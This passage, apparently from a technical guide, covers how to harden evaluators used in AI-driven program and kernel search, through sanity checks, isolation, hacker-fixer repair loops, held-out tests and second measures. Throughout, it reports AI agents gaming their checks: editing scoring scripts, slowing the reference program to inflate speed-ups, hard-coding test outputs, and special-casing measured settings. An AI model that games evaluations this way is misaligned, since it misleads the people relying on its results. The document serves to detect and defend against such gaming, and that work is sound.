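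Known-answer cases test whether the evaluator computes the right score. The user picks a problem small or simple enough to solve by hand, or one with a proven optimal solution, and compares the evaluator's score with the correct one. A submission that does nothing should score badly, but checking this would not reveal the errors in units, signs and formulas that known-answer cases reveal. Known-answer cases can still miss flaws that appear only on large inputs.

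A third way to test an evaluator is to plant a specific flaw in a correct program and check that its score falls. For example, one could make an ordinary cache rule declare less bookkeeping data than it uses. If the hit rate rises and nothing flags the false declaration, a search can find the same advantage. But people plant only the flaws they think of, so BenchJack assigns the job to an AI agent with a list of past failures.

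Searching on scrambled data can help expose flaws that nobody thought to check for. The user destroys the pattern that a good candidate ought to use, then runs the entire search again. Any gain that remains must come from chance, overfitting or a flaw in the evaluator. Suppose a cache holds 1,000 of 10,000 objects of equal size, and each request is equally likely to be for any of them. Whichever objects an eviction rule discards, 10% of requests on average will find their object in the cache. If the objects are 400 bytes each, and a rule's declared bookkeeping data is 16 bytes per object when it actually uses 40, the cache will hold about 6% too many objects and the hit rate will rise to 10.6%. Over a million requests, that difference is far too large to be due to chance.

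The scrambling has to remove everything a candidate could legitimately use. Shuffling real requests would hide which objects people had asked for recently, but some objects would still be requested more often than others, and a good rule could benefit from that.

One search on scrambled data is often enough to reveal a gross flaw, but a statistical test needs more. If the real data has no usable pattern, the real search has a one in twenty chance of beating all 19 independently scrambled ones. Few users will run twenty searches when each takes days.

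### Impossible speeds and unstable output

*Case Study* (2026) by Wafer, a company that uses AI agents to write kernels, describes a kernel that appeared to run 104 times faster than the standard version. It was meant to multiply a table of inputs by a large table of weights and then apply softmax, a function that turns each row of results into positive numbers that sum to 1. The kernel requested 256 bytes more fast memory than the chip provides, but the driver software launched it anyway, and it returned meaningless numbers after 0.02 milliseconds. Either of two further checks would have exposed the error.

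The evaluator compared the output with the correct answer and accepted differences of up to 0.001. But each row had 16,384 entries, so the average correct entry was only about 0.00006. Almost any output of very small numbers would pass, and all zeros would pass whenever no correct entry exceeded 0.001. Testing a submission that does nothing could have revealed this before the search began. A test case with a known answer in which one entry is close to 1 could have revealed it too, because an output of small numbers would be wrong by nearly 1 at that entry.

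The speed was also physically impossible. Multiplying the tables takes 128 × 16,384 × 16,384, or about 34 billion, multiplications. Finishing in 0.02 milliseconds would require 1.7 quadrillion a second, roughly ten times the peak rate that AMD, the chip's maker, publishes for that precision. This check requires only the minimum work the task takes and the hardware's maximum speed. Other fields have similar limits. A mathematical construction can't exceed a proven upper bound, and no cache rule can beat one that knows all future requests.

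Wafer's staff became suspicious because the number looked wrong. They reran their existing defences on the kernel, and it passed again, but it would not run on a newer version of the driver. They added a determinism check so that they would not have to depend on the driver. The check runs the kernel several times on the same input, with the same random choices, and requires the outputs to match bit for bit. The faulty kernel read whatever happened to be in memory, so its output changed from run to run. The evaluator had already run each kernel repeatedly to detect cheating on the timing, but had discarded the outputs.

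Repeated execution exposes uninitialised memory, conflicts between parallel processes and dependence on leftovers from an earlier run, but it does not catch a program that returns the same wrong answer every time. The speed limit can also miss exploits, because many evaluators report the reference program's running time divided by the submitted program's, and slowing the reference raises that ratio. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that obtained a reported speed-up of 93,862 times in this way. The submitted kernel's own running time could have looked normal. Recording both times and comparing the reference time with its usual value would have exposed the exploit.

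### Exact arithmetic and cautious scores

Numerical tolerances need a different remedy. Computers normally store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so an evaluator for a geometry problem has to allow for rounding error, and a search can exploit that allowance. Tao recommended exact or interval arithmetic, with worst-case scoring wherever uncertainty remains.

In exact arithmetic, the program stores each coordinate without rounding, for example as a fraction of whole numbers. The squared distance between two points with fractional coordinates is also a fraction, so the evaluator can test whether two distances are exactly equal. Crowding a polygon's corners together then gains nothing. The method is slow, and the solution may need coordinates that are awkward to write exactly.

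Interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number and rounds them outward at each step, so the true value always lies between them. This makes it useful for proving inequalities. For example, if the lower bound on the distance between two circles' centres exceeds the upper bound on the sum of their radii, the circles certainly don't overlap. It can't prove that two numbers are equal, because their intervals can overlap even when the numbers differ. For the polygon problem, intervals could show that a proposed solution is wrong, but proving it right would need exact arithmetic or a separate mathematical argument.

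Conservative scoring gives each candidate the lowest value consistent with the uncertainty. Suppose the circles in a packing of 26 overlap each other or cross the edge of the square by at most a billionth of a unit. The evaluator can shrink every radius by a billionth, which makes the packing valid, and score the result. This lowers the sum of the radii by 26 billionths, so the packing still counts as a record only if it beat the previous best by more than that, which rules out records that depended on tiny overlaps.

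*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes an AlphaEvolve evaluator that takes only the centres of the circles from the candidate. It rejects malformed output, computes the radius itself, and may subtract a small penalty for numerical instability. The candidate therefore can't overstate its result. The *Vulcan* simulator would have avoided its accounting problem if it had measured the bookkeeping data instead of relying on a reported figure.

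### Keeping the evaluator out of the candidate's reach

Many exploits require access to something the candidate has no reason to touch, such as the scoring code, the timer or the file of correct answers. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured what happens when an evaluator takes that access away. Their agents improved machine-learning programs on three tasks: credit risk, image classification and the sentiment of sentences. The agents could edit any file in a working folder, including the script that computed the score. The researchers tested two defences:

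- They computed the score with a clean copy of the evaluation code, stored outside the folder.
- They blocked the training program from reading the test data.

They first ran scripted attacks that tried both to change the scoring and to read the test data, 120 times per arrangement of defences with each of two language models. With no defence, both attacks succeeded every time. Each defence alone stopped one attack completely and had no effect on the other. With both defences, neither attack succeeded in any of the 120 trials (95% interval 0 to 3%).

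They also let agents work normally, telling them only to improve the metric. The agents edited the evaluation script or its reporting in half of the trials and never tried to read the test data. That rate is weak evidence about AI agents in general. It counts any edit that affected the reported metric, whatever the edit's purpose. The rate was the same for both models, and each model was run equally often in two agent designs, so a quirk of one design could explain it. Both models were also small and already old by 2026. The result for the defences is more likely to apply to other agents, because a clean copy of the scoring code works the same way however capable the agent is, provided the agent can't get out of its folder.

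The full protection added about 2% to the median running time when the agents changed nothing. With normally working agents, locking the evaluator added 25–31%, partly because these agents triggered more evaluations. That slowdown is moderate for a search whose results somebody intends to publish or use. However, the file monitor ran inside the same process as the training program and could miss files read through another process.

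Isolation can also reduce performance if it leaves the search too little to change. *Vulcan* tested an interface in which an ordinary cache rule picked eight objects and the evolved program only chose which of them to discard. No program broke the simulator's rules. But when the ordinary rule was to discard the least recently used object, the best program improved on the oldest-first rule by 0.05% to 7.76%, while that ordinary rule alone improved on it by 0.04% to 7.53%.

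The eventual design in *Vulcan* gave the evolved program the freedom it needed over decisions, but less access to the rest of the system. The program assigns each object a priority, using a restricted language without direct access to memory, while trusted code keeps the statistics and does the accounting. *Vulcan* reports that programs evolved without control of this bookkeeping had up to half as many cache misses as established rules on particular workloads.

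No amount of isolation helps when the scoring rule itself is incomplete. The scheduler that skipped 99% of its transactions never touched the evaluator.

### Whether patching ever ends

A reasonable objection is that after each repair, the search just exploits the next flaw, and the Berkeley audit supports this. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch all ten benchmarks against BenchJack's exploits, and almost every original exploit stopped working. But when they ran BenchJack on the patched versions, it found new exploits, and only four benchmarks had lost more than half of their exploitable tasks.

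Those four already kept the agent apart from the evaluator and had well-defined output formats. Three rounds of attack and repair reduced their share of exploitable tasks to below 10%, and to zero on OSWorld and on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Zero here means that one tool, run with one coding agent, found no more exploits. In some of the others, the agent and the evaluator ran in the same process, and no patch to the code could separate them. The objection therefore holds for badly designed benchmarks but is much weaker for well-designed ones.

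Zhong and colleagues automated the process and tested it against stronger attackers. They first checked 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work at a computer's command line. Leading AI models could exploit 323 of them, or 16%, without seeing the evaluator's code. The repair procedure then used three AI agents:

1. A hacker tries to pass the evaluator without doing the task, with up to three attempts per round.
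2. A fixer reads the successful attempt and changes the evaluator to reject it.
3. A solver does the task honestly. If its solution no longer passes, the system undoes the change and tells the fixer why.

The cycle repeats until the hacker fails or ten rounds have passed. Repairs that apply to several tasks go into a shared store. During repair the hacker may read the evaluator's code. Hackers with this access twice found the trick of slowing the reference program, while 49 attempts without access never did.

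The procedure ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model, and the final attacks came from stronger ones.

| Attack on the repaired evaluators | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, exploits already published | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 without hints | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, exploits already published | 50% | 39% |
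| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 39% | 17% |

All the KernelBench tasks share one evaluator, which checks the output and measures the running time, so every repair helped every task. For that reason, the researchers measured the evaluator's final strength on a single task. Each of the 77 Terminal Bench tasks in the study has its own tests, and the repairs were much less effective there. A typical program search uses a single evaluator thousands of times, so it is worth repairing thoroughly. But the evaluator is often new and specific to one problem, so earlier repairs won't cover all of it.

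The theorem on hackability rules out a perfect evaluator for most targets, but an imperfect one is enough if the search doesn't reach its flaws or somebody notices when it does. Stronger models will reach more of these flaws, so an evaluator that held up against an older model needs testing again with a newer one. Users who fix an evaluator in the middle of a search also need to rescore the programs in the archive. Otherwise, descendants of the exploit keep their high scores and continue to serve as parents.

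Another reason to keep some sanity checks out of the search loop is that a check that decides which candidates survive becomes part of what the search optimises. Programs that satisfy it only superficially then have an advantage. The user can run the obvious checks on every candidate and save a few others for the winner.

### Good candidates that fail a check

Every real improvement should pass a sanity check, but some checks reject good work. The determinism check, for example, can reject an accurate program if it requires repeated runs to agree in every bit. Programs that add many numbers in parallel may add them in a different order each time, and rounding then changes the last digits of the result. A fairer check would compare the program's variation with that of a trusted program on the same hardware.

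A cap on plausible speed-ups can do the same. The Berkeley scheduling group's program for placing parts of an AI model was about 460 times faster than its slow starting program. A rule that excluded anything more than 100 times faster would have rejected it, but a limit based on the hardware would not have.

Automated repairs can introduce errors of their own. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved money by using one stored reference solution in place of the AI solver. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of compiling custom code, and nothing flagged the error because the reference solution didn't compile code that way. An error like this harms a search more than occasional random rejections do. If a check wrongly rejects 3% of candidates at random, the search will probably propose something similar again, but if it rejects every program that uses a certain technique, the search can't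 pursue that technique at all, and the score history doesn't show that this has happened.

The best protection is to keep a set of correct solutions that work in different ways and rerun them after every change to the evaluator. Atinafu and Cohen ran a similar check using agents that changed nothing. Without any defences, the reported score differed from the trusted one in 7 of 120 trials with one model and 4 of 120 with the other. Treating every mismatch as cheating would have led to false accusations in about 6% and 3% of these trials. The researchers required direct evidence, such as an altered scoring script or a forbidden file access, and recorded the remaining mismatches as inconclusive.

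Some failed checks therefore prove more than others. A schedule with missing transactions is disqualified, as is a kernel whose measured speed is higher than its hardware allows. Unstable digits or a surprisingly large gain are reasons to read the program before deciding.

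## Testing candidates under conditions the search never saw

A program can pass every sanity check and still be better only in the settings the evaluator measured. In one of Gallego's experiments, a language model made a cryptographic routine 8.14 times faster in those settings. In a setting the search had never measured, the new routine ran at 0.90 times the original's speed. Its output was correct in both cases, so only a held-out speed test could reveal the slowdown.

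### New cases, new settings and shifted data

A held-out test can differ from the search in several ways, and each supports a different claim about the target. The examples below are for a transaction scheduler whose search used random workloads of 100 transactions.

| What changes | Example | Claim that a lasting gain supports |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cases | Fresh workloads of 100 transactions from the same generator | The scheduler is better on workloads of this kind, and not just on those used to select it |
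| A setting | Batches of 1,000 transactions, or a different server | The gain extends to that size or that hardware |
| The make-up of the data | Workloads in which most transactions use the same few records | The gain doesn't depend on how the search's data was distributed |

Fresh cases are the easiest to obtain, and ordinary statistics apply to them. The user runs the old and new programs on the same fresh cases, averages the differences and calculates a standard error. Testing in one new setting doesn't give a similar estimate for other settings. For example, tests on workloads of 1,000 transactions give information about only one additional batch size, no matter how many workloads are tested.

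Candidates can perform much worse on data that differ from those used in the search. *RAISE* (2026) tested rules for packing, job scheduling and vehicle routing on 95 datasets with different distributions. Rules from earlier language-model searches performed up to 19 times worse when the distribution changed. This worst-case figure comes from a paper promoting a rival method, which looks for the hardest cases during the search. But independent benchmarking by Sim, Renau and Hart, cited in *MOSAIC* (2026), also found that rules evolved by language models generalised poorly.

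### Gallego's 22 kernel tasks

The most detailed evidence on new settings comes from experiments Gallego published in August 2026. They used 22 kernels for Apple graphics processors, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. In each run, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 started from a working kernel and proposed one revision per round for 10 to 15 rounds. The loop kept a revision only if it scored higher than the best kernel so far.

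The evaluator ran each kernel in three settings, often three problem sizes, and reported the kernel's speed and accuracy in each to the model. The score was the geometric mean of the three speeds, each expressed as a fraction of the hardware's limit. A wrong answer in any setting reduced the score to zero.

Gallego measured the final kernel once on a fourth setting that the search had not used. In some tasks this setting was only a new size. In others it required different arithmetic, such as calculations with another prime number, and in one it changed only the distribution of the data. The models' instructions required a kernel to work with whatever parameters it receives when it runs.

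Of the 65 completed runs, 53 produced a win, meaning a gain of at least 5% over the starting program in the measured settings. In 37 of those, the program also gained at least 5% in the hidden setting. The other 16 wins, or 30%, did not transfer, although no prompt had asked a model to exploit the test.

| Why the gain did not transfer | Wins | Example: measured settings | Example: hidden setting |
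|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning only for the measured settings | 9 | 2.95× | 0.23× |
| An error in code that the search never ran | 2 | 36.5× | Wrong answers |
| A strategy suited only to the measured data or sizes | 3 | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| No room for improvement | 2 | 1.26× | 1.00× |

Most of the nine programs in the first row check a parameter and use fast code for the values that occurred in the search. GPT-5.5's Fourier transform did this for the sizes used in the search and used a much slower method for the rest. One program had no such check. In it, Opus 4.7 had rewritten a multiplication routine that several parts of the program shared. The measured setting needed three copies of the routine per thread, which fitted in the processor's fast registers, but the hidden setting needed fifteen, which did not. In the hidden setting, the program ran at 0.34 times the speed of the starting program.

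The 36.5-fold gain came from a Gemini kernel with separate code for two number systems, but the search had used only one of them. The code for the other had a constant that was wrong by 5 in about 9 billion. GPT-5.5's kernel for the same task used the correct constant and still had a 27-fold gain on the hidden setting, down from 46-fold.

The 6.87-fold gain was in a task that sorts points into buckets and adds them up. During the search the points were spread evenly, and Gemini's program gave each bucket a single worker. In the hidden data, one bucket received about 38% of the points, which its worker had to process one after another. Opus 4.7's program for the same task fell from 8.36 times to 1.18 times the original speed. It lost nearly all of its gain but still counted as a successful transfer because it was above the 5% threshold. The size of the gain on the hidden setting is therefore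 more informative than a pass or fail.

The last row is harmless. In a simulation of sound waves, both the starting program and Opus 4.7's winner already ran at 97% of the hardware's limit on the hidden grid size, so no program could have been much faster there.

These causes are less certain than the count of 16. An AI model, Claude Fable 5, assigned them using written criteria, and Gallego reviewed the results. A second AI grader, which did not see the first one's grades, chose the same category for 15 of 21 programs.

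### How an 8.14-fold gain became a loss

The routine from the opening example performs one round of the sumcheck protocol, which lets someone verify a very large sum without recomputing it. Its input is d tables of numbers. The routine takes a pair of entries from each table and treats them as the heights of a line at positions 0 and 1. It extends each line to position d, then multiplies the heights of the d lines at each position. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number.

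With two tables, let the pairs be a₀, a₁ and b₀, b₁. At position 2 the lines reach 2a₁ − a₀ and 2b₁ − b₀, so the program needs three products:

a₀b₀,  a₁b₁,  (2a₁ − a₀)(2b₁ − b₀)

Every measured setting used d = 2 and the Goldilocks prime. In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 added a branch that calculates the three products directly when d = 2, which it called "the benchmark case". The score rose, so the search kept the branch. Other values of d went to a general loop, whose speed had no effect on the score.

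The hidden setting had d = 3 and a smaller prime, BabyBear. The program used its general loop and gave correct answers, but more slowly than the starting program. The branch is the likely cause of the slowdown, but the hidden setting changed both d and the prime, and one measurement can't separate their effects.

A second run makes the prime a plausible cause too. Gallego repeated the search with new random choices, and its winner was 5.3 times faster in the measured settings but 0.89 times as fast in the hidden one. This program had no branch for d = 2. In separate tests, it was 3.7 to 11 times faster with the Goldilocks prime, but only 0.85 to 1.17 times as fast with BabyBear. The model had improved the multiplication code for Goldilocks and left the BabyBear code as it was. When a program fails a test that changes several conditions together, changing them one at a time can help identify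 the cause.

The hidden setting did leave room for improvement. GPT-5.5's program for the same task was 10.1 times faster in the measured settings and 4.28 times faster in the hidden one.

### Telling the model about the test

Three of the cryptographic task descriptions revealed the hidden setting by mistake, and four winning programs contained code written specifically for that setting. All four passed and are counted among the 37 successes, so the 30% failure rate may understate how often programs fail under conditions the search never saw.

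Gallego then reran these three tasks with each model, once with the original description, which disclosed the hidden setting, and once with that disclosure removed. In the nine runs with the original description, four winning programs had special code for the hidden setting. Without the disclosure, the winners of the four matching runs had no such code. GPT-5.5 did cover the hidden setting in one other program without being told about it, because it included a standard output length that it could have known from published specifications. It tuned its code for every length, and the gain transferred to the hidden setting.

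The pass rate hardly changed, from seven of nine with the disclosure to eight of nine without it. Gallego highlights a lattice cryptography task on which GPT-5.5's hidden-setting speed fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times that of the starting program once the description no longer revealed the answer. But on the same task, Gemini rose from 0.54 to 2.17 and Opus 4.7 went from wrong answers to 2.29, though neither had used special-case code when the disclosure was present. With one run per condition, ordinary variation between runs could explain all three changes. The experiment is good evidence that disclosure leads to special cases, but provides little evidence of how much they inflate the pass rate.

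### Rules for a held-out test

Gallego's first rule is to search everything the model can read for clues to the hidden setting. As the theorem on exact settings suggests, the hidden setting should also come from a wide range rather than a short public list. Avoiding round values helps too. Two programs that GPT-5.5 had tuned for grid sizes such as 256 and 1,024 failed on grids of 192 and 1,536, which aren't powers of two.

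The test has to measure performance as well as correctness. On the hidden setting, eight of the nine programs tuned only for the measured settings gave correct answers but ran more slowly than the starting program, so a test of correctness alone would have passed them.

Telling a model in the prompt not to use special cases is a poor substitute for testing its program. The sumcheck instructions prohibited hard-coding parameter values. Opus 4.7 followed this rule by writing a program that read d at run time, but the program then branched on the value.

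Finally, Gallego recommends reporting the cause of each failure along with the failure rate. A 30% rate would mean something very different if all 16 programs had run out of room for improvement.

The rate is specific to this experiment. All measurements come from one Apple M1 Pro chip, with one run for each pair of task and model. Even if the 53 wins were independent, the 95% interval would be about 20% to 44%, and wins on the same task are probably related. Gallego repeated three of Opus 4.7's runs. One reproduced its successful transfer and the sumcheck run reproduced its loss, but the run for the multiplication routine that ran out of registers no longer produced a win.

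A hidden setting, like any reused test data, loses its value if the user sees the result, changes the prompt and searches again.

### Features that work alone but not together

A held-out test can also combine things that the search tested separately. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to 30 programming tasks, ranging from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of 110,000. For each task, AI coding agents received a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each covering one feature, and repeatedly revised their programs to pass these tests. An average of 93 hidden tests per task then checked the same features in combination.

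In the database task, for example, the visible tests separately cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations, and each task comes with a reference program that passes both the visible and hidden tests. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests with every model, but their pass rates on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between the two rates was 43 to 48 percentage points with each of three search strategies. Larger tasks tended to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

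The most extreme program was a "compiler" that stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

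Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, each feature worked on its own but didn't share information with the others. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't recognise columns that came from a join.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which is too broad. Combining features is harder than implementing them separately, so an honest but unfinished program would also score lower on the hidden tests. Their results support this reading. When they added combined tests to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks, so missing feedback can't be the whole explanation. The database result is also imprecise because the task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth 9 points.

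An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, applied a similar comparison to 43 kernel tasks. The visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole AI model with it. In 73.8% of cases the kernel became faster but training did not. The difference between the success rates on the two scores grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 rounds of search to 57.8 after 100, so searching longer made the visible score less reliable. But some of these failures may be harmless. If a kernel accounts for 2% of training time, doubling its speed saves only 1%, which could be too small to detect given the noise in the timings.

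### When a specialised program is a real improvement

The sumcheck program failed its held-out test, but it would still greatly help someone who only uses two tables and the Goldilocks prime. If a program is needed for only one setting, tuning it to that setting is ordinary engineering, and a test in another setting is irrelevant.

It can be hard to decide which features of the test belong to the target. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two kernels by GPT-5.5 that raised this question. The first, for a neural-network calculation with 64 channels, had the number 64 written into a loop, which allowed the compiler to generate faster code. It ran 2.2 times as fast as the standard version but would give wrong answers with more than 64 channels. Two AI reviewers classified it as an exploit, but the researchers overruled them because the task specified 64 channels.

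The second kernel was supposed to calculate ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs were between 0 and 1, so the correct output was the same as the input. When the input had the dimensions used in the test, the kernel returned it unchanged, and the reported speed-up was 374 times. Zhang and colleagues rejected this kernel because replacing negative numbers is the whole purpose of ReLU.

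To expose a shortcut that works in only one setting, a test has to keep that setting and change something else. Their evaluator therefore keeps the dimensions fixed, multiplies the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1, and requires correct answers each time. A test with new dimensions would have missed the ReLU exploit, because the kernel does the proper calculation for any dimensions other than those in the original test.

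Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead use various input configurations in their Sakana AI benchmark, described in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They want kernels for general use and consider a single configuration unsuitable for finding them. The two groups disagree more about what kind of kernel to look for than about how to test it.

Another kernel that Zhang and colleagues examined is harder to judge. It multiplies a long row of numbers one by one, recording each intermediate product, and stops when the product becomes exactly zero. The remaining outputs are already set to zero. The researchers count this as an exploit because the test inputs were small enough for the product to reach zero quickly. Yet multiplying zero by any finite number gives zero, so the answers are correct for all finite inputs. Only the speed depends on the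 data. If the product never reached zero, the program would have to process the whole row and could lose its 4.3-fold speed advantage. The hidden tests couldn't show this because they checked only correctness on the altered inputs.

Asking for a specialised program doesn't guarantee one. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) found that language models generated essentially the same kernel configurations whatever input size the prompt specified. A simple check is to tune one program for small inputs and another for large ones, then run both on both sizes. If the specialisation is real, each should outperform the other on the size it was tuned for.

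Some methods are designed to produce specialised rules. *MOSAIC* builds a set of rules for different regions of a problem, and *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization using LLMs* (2026) describes other work that groups similar cases and develops rules for each group. A fair held-out test of such a system uses fresh cases from every group and includes the step that chooses which rule to apply.

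### Choosing the conditions from the target

The frequency of each condition determines whether a specialised program is worth using. Suppose a fraction q of the old program's running time is spent in the measured setting and the rest in the hidden one. With the sumcheck speeds, the overall speed-up is

1 / ( q/8.14 + (1 − q)/0.90 )

If the time is split equally, the new program is 1.62 times faster overall. It breaks even when q is about 11%. Keeping the old program for the hidden setting would raise the equal-split speed-up to 1.78 times. A program that fails a hidden test can therefore still be useful if the user knows where it fails and can reliably switch to the old one there.

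A good way to choose test conditions is to start with a record of the input sizes, data and machines used in the past few months, along with any planned changes. *KernelBand* (2025) takes a step in this direction by timing kernels on ten or more input shapes and comparing total running times, so the shapes that take longest count most. This weighting matches real use only if the shapes appear in the test in the same proportions as in users' work.

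For each condition, the user can then decide what the program must do:

- If the condition is common, the program should be both correct and better than the old one.
- If it is rare but possible, correct answers and a tolerable speed may be enough.
- If it can't occur, the test should leave it out.

Established test suites, like records of use, have gaps. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, and whose developers had relied on a suite of more than 900 valid programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests in *SpecBench* and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that it should have rejected. It passed more than 97% of the tests on valid programs that combined features. The failures matter to programmers who depend on the compiler to catch mistakes, though someone who compiles only code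 that another compiler has already accepted could ignore most of them.

The change also has to disturb whatever a shortcut might depend on. One kernel in the study by Zhang and colleagues was meant to multiply each column of a table by that column's label, +1 or −1, but it used the row's label instead and still passed all four versions of the test. The answer was an average over about a billion random entries, and multiplying every entry by the same number did not relate the entries to the labels. A table with high values only in the columns labelled +1 would have exposed the mistake, because the two calculations would give clearly different averages.

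## Cross-checking with a second measure

A held-out test usually changes the cases or settings but keeps the same measure, so any error in the measure remains. A cross-check metric can expose such an error because it measures the target differently and the search does not optimise it. For a transaction scheduler, measuring throughput on a real database would show whether a gain in simulated makespan depends on the simulator's assumption that every read or write takes the same time.

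The second measure must tend to rise when the target improves, and its errors must be independent of the score's errors. Suppose a simulator scores a scheduler's speed. The length of the scheduler's code is unrelated to the simulator's errors, but it doesn't measure speed. A second simulator with the same timing assumption would measure speed with the same errors as the first.

### What correlated errors do to a check

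Suppose the true quality of candidates follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score and the check each add a normal error with variance 1. Half of the variance in scores comes from real differences, so the shrinkage weight is 0.5. A candidate that scores 3 therefore has an expected true quality of 1.5 and an expected error of 1.5.

If r is the correlation between the two errors, then

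expected check reading = 1.5 + r × 1.5

If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the check gives the true value of 1.5 on average. If r is 0.8, it gives 2.7 on average. The candidate is equally good in both cases, but with r at 0.8 the user sees a shortfall of 10% instead of 50% and will probably take the gain as confirmed.

Combining the two readings doesn't help unless the user knows about the correlation. If the errors are independent, the best estimate of true quality is the sum of the readings divided by 3. For readings of 3 and 2.7, that gives 1.9, which is too high. When r = 0.8, the correct divisor is 3.8, which gives 1.5 again. The correlated check also adds very little information. With the score alone, the standard deviation of the candidate's true quality is 0.71. An independent check reduces it to 0.58, but the correlated one reduces it only to 0.69.

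To estimate the correlation, a user needs a few dozen candidates whose true quality is known from a better source. Without them, the best guide is a list of what the two measures share, such as training data, simulation code, hardware, or language models from the same family.

### Plotting the score and the check together

A simple way to use a cross-check metric is to record it for every new best candidate, hide it from the model, and plot it beside the score. Early in a search, both usually rise. If the score later keeps rising while the cross-check metric levels off or falls, the later gains in score probably don't reflect real progress.

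Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They studied reward models, which predict which of two answers a person will prefer and are used to train language models. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements of 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored those answers with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

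In one method, they sampled n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then followed

G(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

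The decline is slow under plain sampling because the divergence is only about ln n − 1 for n samples. If the peak came at 100 samples, then by the formula the whole gain would be lost at about five million. Methods that build on their best earlier results can diverge faster. When Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

How the second measure changes as the score rises helps to identify the problem. Gao and colleagues prove that if true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, expected true quality always rises with the score. In the example above, it rises half as fast. So if the second measure rises more slowly than the score, ordinary selection inflation can explain the gap, and a fresh measurement corrects for it. If the second measure falls, it needs another explanation, such as occasional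 extreme errors or a flaw in the evaluator that the search has begun to exploit.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) extended this work to a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula includes the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, and explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Both studies treat the gold model's scores as the truth, so their curves measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model and leave out the gold model's own errors about what people want.

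A second measure can improve along with the score being optimised. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that rewrites its own agents and selects them by a numeric grade. The researchers also measured how often the agents exploited the evaluator on kernel tasks, but didn't count this rate in the grade. The rate fell as the agents improved, although the experiment doesn't show which rewrites caused the drop.

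### Kernels timed alone and in training

For program search, the best evidence comes from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the earlier kernel study that Zhao and colleagues presented at an ICLR workshop in 2026. The study cross-checked the speed of the kernel alone against a hidden score, the speed of training a whole AI model, and most of the gains failed this check.

The researchers tested three language models in five versions of the search, with three runs of 100 steps for each task. In the basic version, most kernels improved only on the score, whichever model was used: 70.5% with GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0% with Gemini 3 Pro and 84.0% with Claude Opus 4.5.

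These rates depend on a strict threshold. A kernel counted as a failure if it ran faster alone but training speed was at or below 1.0 times the original, or if the training test broke down. A kernel that makes no difference to training would score at or below 1.0 about half the time because of timing noise. Noise could therefore explain many of the failures, but not rates of 70% to 84%. Some kernels probably slowed the training or didn't work in it.

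The other four versions asked the model to review its own search history for signs that it was exploiting the benchmark. When the review followed each new best score, the failure rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. Reviewing after a random 15% of steps gave 61.5%, but 10% and 20% gave 81.6% and 79.9%. There is no obvious reason why only the middle frequency should help, so part of the benefit may be chance. On a set of ten algorithm problems, where the hidden test used more cases under the same measure, reviewing every new best score raised the failure rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. These reviews add no new measurement. The model sees only the history that the score produced, which may not show whether a gain is real.

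### Control scores for molecules and proteins

Designers of drugs and proteins often search with a learned model that predicts a property from a molecule's structure, because making and testing each molecule is slow. Renz and colleagues proposed a cheap check for such searches in 2019. The search optimises the prediction of one model, and two other models, which have no influence on the search, score the same molecules:

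- One has the same training data as the first model but a different random start. If its score falls behind, the search is exploiting accidents of a single trained model.
- The other learned the same property from different data. If it falls behind by more, the search is also exploiting peculiarities of the first model's data.

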